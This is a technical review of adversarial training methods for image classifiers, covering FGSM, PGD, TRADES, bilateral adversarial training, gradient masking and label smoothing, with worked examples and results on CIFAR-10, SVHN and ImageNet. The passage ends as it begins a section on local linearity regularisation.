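# Faster and more robust adversarial training: linearisation, bilateral schemes and weight perturbation

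## The min-max objective and why it is expensive

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models, above all neural networks that classify images, resistant to inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. An ordinary image classifier learns from labelled photographs. In adversarial training, an algorithm first alters each photograph so that the current network does badly on it, and the network then learns from the altered version under the original label. The idea dates from 2013 and 2014, and most later work builds on a 2017 version. That version gives real resistance, but training takes several times as much computation, and the network loses much of the resistance it shows on its training images when it is given new ones.

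### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) found such changes by searching for those that most increased a network's prediction error. People could hardly see the changes, which could also fool a second network trained on different images.

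A threat model defines "slightly" by specifying which changes an attacker may make. The most common one limits the L∞ norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, to a radius ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. The attacker may change every value in the image at once within this limit. Papers write the same limit as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on how they scale pixel values. A white-box attacker knows the network's weights, while a black-box attacker does not.

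All of this assumes that a change within ε doesn't alter the true label, which is mostly right at 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small human study on images altered by AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that has been the usual test since 2020. They estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of the images.

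Four datasets recur in this research. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes and is harder. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has small colour images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. ImageNet, in its usual version, has over a million larger training photographs in a thousand classes and another 50,000 for validation. Early papers also use MNIST, a set of small grey handwritten digits on which robustness is much easier to achieve.

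### The objective of 2017

A network with weights θ assigns probabilities to the possible labels of an image x. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the probability of the correct label y shrinks, and ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

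$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that makes the loss largest for one image and the current weights. The outer minimization is training, which chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. If the inner maximum for an image is small enough, no permitted change can fool the network on that image, including any change found by future attacks.

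The guarantee depends on finding the highest loss within the ε-box, but the loss of a deep network has many local maxima as a function of the image, and no fast method is sure to find the largest. In practice, an attack algorithm finds a point where the loss is high, and training lowers the loss there. If the attack is weak, training leaves points with higher loss untouched. For the same reason, the robust accuracy reported in a paper, which is the accuracy on test images after a stated attack, is an upper estimate that a stronger attack may lower.

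### One step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the cheapest attack in wide use, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A forward pass through the network gives the loss. A backward pass gives its gradient with respect to the image, that is, how fast the loss would change with each pixel value. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

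$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For a linear classifier, this single step solves the inner problem exactly. For example, a classifier with three features and weights w = (2, −3, 1) predicts the positive class when the score w·x is above zero. The input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) belongs to the positive class and is classified correctly, with a score of 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.4. The loss rises as the score falls, so the loss gradient has the opposite signs to the weights, (−, +, −). With ε = 0.1, FGSM therefore moves the input to (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), where the score is 0.8 − 1.5 + 0.5 = −0.2 and the prediction is wrong. The score fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. No other point in the box gives a lower score, because each feature contributes to the score separately and has already moved by the full ε in the direction that lowers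 it.

The damage also grows with the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score moves by εmn, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 8/255 the score can shift by about 96 times the average weight magnitude. On MNIST, a linear model that classified 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1).

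Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same step to work on them, and it often does work as an attack on undefended networks. The argument is weaker as a description of the loss surface. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how networks behave along straight lines leading away from an image and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions.

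Curvature matters because FGSM chooses its full step using only the slope at the starting point. Suppose that shifting a single pixel by δ changes the loss by δ − 12δ². The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so with ε = 0.1 FGSM jumps to δ = 0.1. The loss there changes by 0.1 − 0.12 = −0.02, so the attack has made the image easier to classify. The maximum is at about δ = 0.042, where the loss is about 0.021 higher than at the start.

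### Several steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps and computes a new gradient before each one. (It is called descent because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.) In the example, steps of 0.025 take δ to 0.025 and then to 0.05. The slope is negative there, so the next step goes back, and the attack stays near the peak with a loss 0.018 to 0.020 above the start.

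For an image, PGD starts at a random point inside the ε-box and runs for K rounds. In each round, it computes the gradient of the loss at the current point and moves every pixel by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then projects the result back onto the box by moving any pixel that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest edge. Implementations also clip values to the valid pixel range. The attack outputs the image from the last round.

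$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here Π is the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. Each image gets a new random start in every epoch (full pass through the training data), so training covers different parts of the box.

Their case for PGD is empirical. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found many separate local maxima with very similar loss values and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher loss, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. Five images are a small sample, and they conceded that isolated higher maxima could exist.

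After computing the altered images, adversarial training updates the weights as usual. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, because the gradient of the loss at the worst-case image is then also a gradient of the worst-case loss. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks, but the training loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

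The CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on unaltered test images (clean accuracy), compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty, so the figure depends on the attack used to measure it. On MNIST, robust accuracy was still 89.3% against the strongest attack, even with a far larger ε of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks that were too small could end up predicting the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

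### Counting the cost

An ordinary weight update needs one forward and one backward pass. Every PGD step needs another pair, because the gradient at the new point depends on the point, and the steps have to run one after another. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore put the cost of training with K attack steps at roughly K + 1 times that of ordinary training. Their own timings, for a wide residual network (a standard image architecture), come out a little lower:

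| Dataset | Attack steps K | Training time (minutes) | Ratio to ordinary training | K + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 780 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 5,418 | 6.9 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 811 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 2,053 | 2.5 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 5,157 | 6.4 | 8 |

Part of the shortfall is probably because an attack step needs gradients only for the image, not the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues give a similar figure of nine times the compute of a regular iteration for the ten-step attack that was common practice by 2024.

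Slowdown ratios are easier to compare across papers than absolute training times. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that ordinary training by then took minutes on CIFAR-10 and hours on ImageNet. Taking eight or ten times as long is an annoyance on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it put the method out of reach for most groups. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used 53 machines with one GPU each, and Shafahi and colleagues cite another ImageNet effort that took 128 GPUs.

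### Why one attack step is risky to train on

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to train on FGSM examples, with K = 1, an approach that predates PGD training. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network finds least likely. At ε = 8, the network classified 74.5% of these one-step images correctly, nearly as many as clean ones. Almost none of this robustness carried over to an attack that took several small steps towards the least likely class, where accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training.

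One cause is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but gradient attacks fail to find them because the gradient is uninformative. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained how one-step training can produce it. Training lowers the loss at the point FGSM reaches. The network can achieve this by becoming robust throughout the box, or by curving the loss surface so sharply near the image that FGSM reaches a harmless point. Both solutions score equally well on the training objective, and the weights affect the strength of both the attack and the defence.

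Their measurements on Kurakin's network point to the curved surface as the explanation. The one-step attack achieved 19% of an iterative attack's loss on a standard network, but only 7% on the network trained on one-step examples. The average gradient was larger than in the standard network, so the surface had not simply gone flat. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient, enough to leave the curved area around the image, raised the network's error rate under the one-step attack from 26.6% to 64.8% within the same overall ε. Even perturbations computed on a different, undefended network did better than the white-box attack, causing up to 36.3% error. This is a strong sign of masking, because access to the network should help an attacker.

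In their experiments, though, the random step did not make one-step training robust to multi-step attacks. An MNIST network trained on the randomised attack scored above 90% against that attack but 18.0% against PGD with twenty steps. Masking was also widespread among other kinds of defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and circumvented seven.

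Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network trained on FGSM images classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 8, but only 76.6% of clean images. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and the perturbation is so regular that a network can learn to recover the label from it. In the linear example, the added pattern has the signs (−, +, −) for an input of the positive class and (+, −, +) for an input of the negative class, so a model that detects the pattern can classify the input without using the rest of the image. In their experiments, the effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and also when it took several steps.

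*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this account. In its experiments, networks classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones even when the attack did not use the true label. It proposes that, after one-step training, moving along the FGSM direction can lower the loss, as in the curved example above. If so, label leaking is partly gradient masking. Under either explanation, high accuracy against FGSM is poor evidence that a network trained on FGSM is robust.

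One-step training may still work when ε is small. Mądry and colleagues noted that the loss is then often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. Later attempts to use a single step at ε = 8/255 ran into catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly falls to near zero.

### TRADES

Training only on adversarial examples costs clean accuracy, 95.2% against 87.3% in the network above, and the 2017 objective has no setting that controls the exchange. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two kinds. Some images the network gets wrong even without an attack. Others it gets right, but they lie within ε of a decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. The TRADES objective gives each kind its own term:

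$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the network's list of label probabilities for x, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far two such lists differ. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises the largest change in prediction an attacker can cause, whether or not the prediction was right. Zhang and colleagues wrote 1/λ for the weight on the second term and allowed other loss functions in it. Later papers usually use β and KL, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) does, but differ in the order of KL's two arguments.

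TRADES also uses PGD for its attack, but maximises the divergence without using the label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so PGD could not move from there. The attack therefore starts from the image plus a tiny amount of random noise. With ten attack steps per update, TRADES needs no less computation than PGD adversarial training.

A larger β raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. In tests on a small residual network for CIFAR-10, β = 0.1 gave 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy, β = 1 gave 87.0% and 44.7%, and β = 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. On the larger architecture that Mądry's group had used, β = 6 reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy against PGD with twenty steps. For standard adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues measured 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy against the same attack. That lead of almost ten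 points made TRADES a second baseline alongside the 2017 method, and Bartoldson and colleagues still used it in 2024, with β = 5.

### The gap between training and test images

TRADES and standard adversarial training both run a multi-step attack at every update, and many later variants are designed to reduce this computation. Others address the gap between robustness on training images and on test images, which more computing time does not close. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), a wide residual network classified almost all of its training images correctly even under attack, but its accuracy on attacked test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. On MNIST the gap was small. Longer training can make the problem worse through robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports that, past a certain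 point, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the loss on attacked test images rises.

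## Bilateral adversarial training: perturbing the image and the label, 2018–2019

Bilateral adversarial training (BAT) was an early attempt to make adversarial training both faster and more robust. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, cut the seven attack steps of the 2017 method to one and altered each training image's label as well as its pixels. An altered label is a list of probabilities, so a photograph of a cat might be labelled 85% cat, with the other 15% shared among the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10 they reported 63.7% robust accuracy, compared with 47.2% for standard adversarial training, but much of that gain depended on the attack used to measure it.

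### Two experiments behind the method

Wang and Zhang began by asking whether seven attack steps were necessary. They trained one network in the standard way, with seven PGD steps of size 2, and another with two steps of size 8. Both used ε = 8/255 and a random start. By the K + 1 count, two-step training needs about three eighths as much computation as seven-step training.

| Training attack | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
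|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps of size 2 | 88.0 | 57.0 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 47.2 |
| 2 steps of size 8 | 88.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 46.7 | 46.2 |

The network that took less computation to train was about one point worse. Wang and Zhang took this as a sign that robustness comes from something other than fitting strong adversarial examples. A simpler explanation is that two large steps already make a decent attack. They reduced the standard network's accuracy to 53.0%, while seven small steps reduced it to 51.2%.

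Their other experiment measured the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the input image. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 test images, it was 395 for an undefended network and 3.8 for an adversarially trained one. On correctly classified images alone, the averages were 23.6 and 0.4. Wang and Zhang hypothesised that small gradients cause robustness, because when the loss is almost flat around an image, a gradient attack can barely increase it, even with many steps.

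A small gradient at the image itself is weak protection, though, because FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's signs and move the image just as far when the gradient is tiny. The smallest gradient in the experiment, about 3 × 10⁻³², occurred in the undefended network, on an image it classified correctly. Later measurements in the paper's appendix also limit the hypothesis. On ImageNet, the average squared gradient of the BAT network was almost four times that of a network trained with multi-step PGD. Wang and Zhang conceded that gradient size separates defended networks from undefended ones but can't be used to rank the defended ones.

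### A bound on the loss when image and label both move

The link between gradients and adversarial training comes from a first-order approximation. Let x′ and y′ be the altered image and label. Near the original pair, the loss is roughly

$$L(x', y') \approx L(x, y) + \nabla_x L(x,y) \cdot (x' - x) + \nabla_y L(x,y) \cdot (y' - y)$$

No pixel may change by more than ε_x, so a pixel with slope g adds at most ε_x|g| to the loss. Summing over all pixels gives ε_x times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the L1 norm of the gradient. The same argument applies to the label, where no entry may change by more than ε_y:

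$$L(x', y') \lesssim L(x, y) + \varepsilon_x \|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1 + \varepsilon_y \|\nabla_y L(x,y)\|_1$$

An FGSM step reaches the image part of this bound exactly, as it does for a linear classifier, so to first order, training on altered images minimises the clean loss plus a penalty on the gradient. Adding such a penalty to the loss directly would require second derivatives to update the weights, which Wang and Zhang considered far too slow for large networks.

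The usual cross-entropy loss is L = −Σ y_k log p_k, where y_k is the label's value for class k and p_k is the predicted probability of that class. Its slope with respect to y_k is −log p_k, which grows without limit as p_k approaches zero. Keeping the sum of these slopes small therefore means keeping every class's probability away from zero. This opposes the clean loss, which pushes the model towards complete certainty.

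The image part of the bound holds only where the loss is close to linear. Tramèr and colleagues measured larger gradients after one-step training, but the loss there was sharply curved, so this part of the bound doesn't rule them out.

BAT searches for the worst image and the worst label separately. It computes the altered label from the predictions on the clean image, and it computes the altered image without using the altered label. It then updates the weights on the resulting pair. The training batches contain no clean images.

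### The adversarial label

Write c for the true class, n for the number of classes and v_k = −log p_k for the slope of class k. Among the wrong classes, the one with the highest probability has the smallest slope, v_MC ("most confusing"), and the one with the lowest probability has the largest, v_LL ("least likely"). Let v̄ be the average slope of the wrong classes. BAT takes a total of ε_y away from the true class, leaving it with 1 − ε_y, and gives each wrong class the share

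$$y'_k = \frac{\varepsilon_y}{n-1} \cdot \frac{v_k - v_{MC} + \gamma}{\bar v - v_{MC} + \gamma}, \qquad k \neq c$$

The small constant γ, for example 0.01, prevents division by zero. It also gives the most confusing class a tiny share, because that class's numerator is γ alone.

The budget ε_y follows from a condition on the finished label. The true class must keep at least β times the probability of any other class, and the largest competing share always belongs to the least likely class. Setting 1 − ε_y equal to β times that share and solving for ε_y gives the largest permitted budget:

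$$\varepsilon_y = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{\beta}{n-1} \cdot r}, \qquad r = \frac{v_{LL} - v_{MC} + \gamma}{\bar v - v_{MC} + \gamma}$$

The ratio r equals 1 when all wrong classes are equally likely. It approaches n − 1 when one wrong class is far less likely than the others, which are all equally likely. The budget therefore lies between 1/(1 + β) and 1/(1 + β/(n − 1)). Wang and Zhang used β = 9 on CIFAR-10, so the true class loses between 10% and 50% of its probability. An infinite β gives the ordinary label.

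When the wrong classes are equally likely, each gets ε_y/(n − 1). This is label smoothing, a routine training technique that takes a fixed amount of probability from the true class and spreads it evenly. Wang and Zhang therefore described label smoothing as a special case of an adversarial change to the label.

For example, suppose four classes have predictions p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03), the first class is true, β = 9 and γ = 0.01. The slopes of the wrong classes are 1.609, 2.659 and 3.507, with an average of 2.592. The ratio is r = 1.907/0.992 = 1.92, and the budget is 1/(1 + 3 × 1.92), or about 0.148. The label becomes (0.852, 0.0005, 0.053, 0.095), giving the true class exactly nine times the probability of the class with the lowest prediction.

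It may seem odd that the class the network has all but ruled out receives most of the probability. The aim is to raise the loss, and moving a small amount of probability from the true class to class k raises the loss by that amount times v_k − v_c. The gain is largest where p_k is smallest. The losses for this example show the effect:

| Label, with 0.148 taken from the true class | Class at 20% | Class at 7% | Class at 3% | Loss |
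|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original label (nothing taken) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Label smoothing | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.69 |
| BAT | 0.0005 | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.78 |
| Everything on the least likely class | 0 | 0 | 0.148 | 0.82 |

The last row is the true worst case for this budget. Goibert and Dohmatob solved this maximisation exactly in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) and trained on the resulting labels without altering any images. BAT's heuristic formula approximates that solution but spreads the probability over several classes.

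The label gives the most confusing class a near-zero share because the image attack described below moves images towards that class. In the example, the network gives the class a probability of 0.20 and the label gives it 0.0005, so the update pushes it down almost as hard as the ordinary label would. Label smoothing would push it down less, because it gives the class 0.049. Wang and Zhang also tried a simpler formula with shares proportional to v_k, which gives the most confusing class a larger share. On CIFAR-10, the simpler formula scored 51.1% under PGD-100, compared with 52.9% for the main formula.

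BAT's labels are adversarial only when the budget is fixed. If β is fixed instead, label smoothing can take 0.25 from the true class in the example, which raises the loss to 0.92, above BAT's 0.78. The experiments compared the two methods at the same β, so harsher labels do not obviously explain the difference between them.

### One step towards the most confusing class

For the image, BAT starts at a random point x⁰ in the ε-box and takes one step that lowers the loss for the most confusing class, y_MC. Lowering that loss makes the network more confident in the wrong answer:

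$$x' = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{0} - \varepsilon_x \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{0}, y_{MC}))\big)$$

The one-step attack of Kurakin and colleagues aimed at the least likely class rather than the most confusing one. Wang and Zhang tested both targets on a network they had trained with random-start FGSM. Its accuracy was 55.8% under plain FGSM, 55.4% under a step towards the most confusing class and 75.5% under a step towards the least likely one. They suggested that aiming at the least likely class wastes the step because a small change can rarely turn a picture into something that looks very different.

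The random start makes the perturbation weaker but less regular. Suppose the attack raises a pixel's value. The pixel's offset from its original value starts at random between −ε and +ε, increases by ε and is capped at +ε. Half of such pixels end at +ε and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and +ε, so the average change is three quarters of ε. On the same network, this weaker attack, FGSM with a random start, left accuracy at 63.6%. In training, the irregularity makes it harder for the network to recover the label from the perturbation.

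Wang and Zhang compared three one-step attacks, each with and without the random start. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on every combination and tested it with white-box attacks and with FGSM images computed on an undefended network:

| One-step training attack | Random start | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | Transferred FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | no | 55.2 | 99.1 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| FGSM | yes | 89.8 | 55.8 | 48.0 | 88.0 |
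| Least likely class | no | 92.6 | 97.9 | 0.0 | 80.9 |
| Least likely class | yes | 91.4 | 46.6 | 36.0 | 88.2 |
| Most confusing class | no | 86.4 | 70.7 | 40.3 | 84.3 |
| Most confusing class | yes | 89.9 | 62.6 | 48.4 | 87.1 |

Training on plain FGSM produced extreme label leaking, with 99.1% accuracy on FGSM images, 55.2% on clean ones and 0% under seven-step PGD. The network trained on attacks that target the least likely class also did better on attacked images than on clean ones, although that attack uses the true label only to exclude it. This supports the argument in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* that such results can occur without label leaking.

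With a random start, FGSM and the step targeting the most confusing class gave similar accuracy under attack, at 48.0% and 48.4%. Without the random start, the targeted step still gave 40.3%, while FGSM gave 0%. Random-start FGSM later became a separate method.

Aiming at a wrong class cannot completely remove label leaking. With two classes, raising the probability of the wrong one is the same as lowering the probability of the right one, so the targeted step and FGSM are the same. With more classes, they stay similar whenever one wrong class is much more probable than the other wrong classes. A year later, the same two researchers acknowledged the general problem in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) and switched to an attack that uses no labels. It pushes the network's internal features for a whole batch of images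 away from those of the clean batch.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The image step alone made training cheaper but not more robust. Under PGD-20, the network trained on it scored 43.4%, about four points below standard adversarial training. The rest of BAT's improvement came from the labels:

| Training attack | Label | Clean | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, most confusing class | original | 89.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
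| One step, most confusing class | smoothed, ε_y = 0.5 | 91.1 | 59.2 | 53.3 |
| One step, most confusing class | adversarial, β = 9 | 90.7 | 59.9 | 55.3 |
| Seven PGD steps | original | 88.0 | 51.2 | 47.6 |
| Seven PGD steps | adversarial, β = 9 | 86.8 | 57.8 | 53.2 |

Plain label smoothing accounts for about ten of the twelve points gained under PGD-20, and BAT's formula for about two. In the same table, training with a one-step attack gave higher robust accuracy than training with a seven-step attack when the labels were adversarial, but lower when they were the original labels. A weaker training attack can give higher robust accuracy if the labels have made the test attack less effective.

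The headline result came from a different training radius. Wang and Zhang trained with ε between 1/255 and 12/255, always tested at 8/255, and found 4/255 best. The version published at the ICCV conference, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2019), gives averages over three training runs. Its last column uses PGD with a margin loss, which measures how far the strongest wrong class is ahead of the true class in the network's raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities:

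| Training | Training ε | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | PGD-100, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, 100 epochs | 8/255 | 90.8 | 54.6 | 52.9 | 51.9 |
| BAT, 200 epochs | 8/255 | 91.0 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 53.8 |
| BAT, 100 epochs | 4/255 | 93.0 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 58.0 |
| BAT, 200 epochs | 4/255 | 92.9 | 66.9 | 63.7 | 60.7 |
| Standard | 8/255 | 88.0 | 47.6 | 47.2 | 48.1 |

The claim of 63.7% against 47.2% compares the fourth row with the last, under cross-entropy PGD-100. Switching to the margin loss lowered BAT's score to 60.7% and raised the baseline's to 48.1%. BAT led by 3.8 points under the margin loss when both methods were trained at 8/255 and BAT used its shorter schedule. The best BAT network's accuracy also fell as the attack took more steps, from 66.9% at 20 steps to 61.4% at 1,000, and to 59.3% at 1,000 steps with the margin loss. Between 20 and 100 steps, it lost 3.2 points while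 the standard network lost 0.4, so the 20-step attack was not finding the worst images for BAT.

The smaller radius may have done better for a legitimate reason, since one-step attacks are more accurate in a smaller box. Wang and Zhang reported label leaking and gradient masking when they trained with one-step attacks at 12/255 or 16/255. Even so, it is not obvious why a network trained only on changes of 4/255 would resist changes of 8/255 better than a network trained on those larger changes.

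SVHN showed a similar pattern. The longer schedule at 4/255 scored 59.1% under PGD-100 and 58.5% under the margin loss, compared with 42.1% and 43.4% for the standard method. The shorter schedule at 8/255 brought no improvement, scoring 42.0% under PGD-100 and 40.9% under the margin loss.

### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

On CIFAR-100, BAT improved clean accuracy but not robustness. Trained at 8/255 with β = 11, it reached 68.7% on clean images, compared with 61.9% for standard training. It scored 22.7% under PGD-100, against 23.4% for the baseline, and 20.6% under the margin loss, against 24.5%. Training for longer and giving the removed probability only to the nine least likely classes raised BAT's PGD-100 accuracy to 25.3%, but the baseline still scored higher under the margin loss. Wang and Zhang attributed the weaker robustness to the small number of images per class, 500 in CIFAR-100 compared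 with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. When they cut CIFAR-10 to 500 images per class, BAT's accuracy under PGD-100 fell to 24.5%.

ImageNet was the main test of speed, and Wang and Zhang trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, on it in about two days using one machine with 8 GPUs. One-step training failed at the usual perturbation radius of 16/255 because of label leaking and gradient masking, so they used two steps of 8/255 each, with β = 100. Training also went very badly without the adversarial labels.

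Their main comparison was with Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), who in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* trained the 152-layer ResNet-152 with 30 PGD steps on 128 GPUs for about 52 hours. That is about 6,650 GPU-hours, against fewer than 400 for BAT's ResNet-50, though part of the difference comes from the smaller network. The table gives accuracy under attacks of 10 and 100 steps. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any mistake, while a randomly targeted one must produce a particular wrong class drawn at random.

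| Network | Clean | Untargeted, 10 | Untargeted, 100 | Random target, 10 | Random target, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAT, ResNet-50 | 58.9 | 14.9 | 4.0 | 45.8 | 24.5 |
| BAT, ResNet-152 | 63.9 | 19.8 | 7.4 | 46.5 | 26.6 |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-152 | 62.3 | 17.1 | 7.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 |

BAT easily beat the 27.9% accuracy that *Adversarial Logit Pairing* had reported under the 10-step randomly targeted attack, though the two used different architectures. It scored lower than Xie and colleagues' 128-GPU network, by 6 points at 10 steps and 15 points at 100. Wang and Zhang pointed out that Xie and colleagues had trained on randomly targeted attacks, the same kind used in the test, and had used about ten times as much computation. Under the harder untargeted attack, both ResNet-152s scored about 7% at 100 steps, so neither offered much protection.

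### Label smoothing and gradient masking

Wang and Zhang argued that their networks did not suffer from gradient masking, because transferred attacks did less damage than white-box ones. The BAT network's accuracy was 88.8% on PGD-20 images generated from an undefended network and 71.0% on images generated from another BAT network, well above its white-box accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the test compares two attacks and both can fail to find the worst-case image.

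Later work gave reasons to suspect that smoothed labels can make a model look more robust than it is. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a wide residual network on clean CIFAR-10 images using very heavy label smoothing and no adversarial training. Its accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 8/255 was 74.8%, far above that of standard adversarial training, and 74.1% when the attack used a margin loss instead. An improved version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, cut accuracy to 6.9%. Another attack, which restarts 20 times from deliberately varied points, cut it to 0.2%. Standard adversarial training stayed at about 49% under both.

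Fu and colleagues derived how smoothing changes the network. Let M_k be the margin by which the raw score of the true class exceeds that of wrong class k. If smoothing mixes the original label with a uniform distribution over K classes in proportions 1 − α and α, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k \neq c} M_k + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq c} e^{-M_k}\Big)$$

Without smoothing, the loss is only the logarithm, which keeps falling as the margins grow. Smoothing adds a term that rises with the margins, so the total loss is lowest at a finite margin. For ten classes and α = 0.9, every margin settles near 0.75. The measured raw scores ranged from about −0.08 to 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 for a network without smoothing. The smoothed network can classify clean images just as well, but its loss varies far less across the input space. The experiments suggest that PGD then easily gets stuck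 in a poor direction unless it restarts or takes larger steps.

BAT's β has a related effect. A network that exactly matched a smoothed CIFAR-10 label with β = 9 would have margins of ln 9, or about 2.2. BAT's smoothed labels also fall in the range where Fu and colleagues saw an effect, which began at a smoothing factor of about 0.3. But smoothing alone didn't protect their network against images transferred from an undefended one, whereas BAT networks resisted those well.

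Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, tested a recipe closer to BAT, with one FGSM step from a random start plus label smoothing. They drew the random noise from a range up to six times ε, then clipped the image back to the ε-box. Without smoothing, PGD-20 reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Raising the smoothing factor to 0.75 lifted it to about 75%, which they attributed to masking. The effect shrank considerably when they trained with ten attack steps instead of one. BAT uses a smaller random start and less smoothing on CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show how much of BAT's own score came from masking. Measuring that requires attacking BAT's networks directly. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) did so and found accuracies far below 60.7%.

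## Making the loss locally linear, 2018–2019

BAT was based on the idea that a robust network has a flat loss around each image. The direct way to flatten the loss is to add a penalty to the training objective, but Wang and Zhang thought that too slow for large networks. Other researchers tried it anyway, penalising first the slope of the loss and then its curvature. In 2019 a group at DeepMind proposed the local linearity regulariser (LLR), which cut the training time of a robust ImageNet network from 36 hours to 7, although part of that reduction came from comparing it with a slow baseline.

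### Penalising the slope

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained on clean images with an extra term for the squared length of the input gradient:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2\Big]$$

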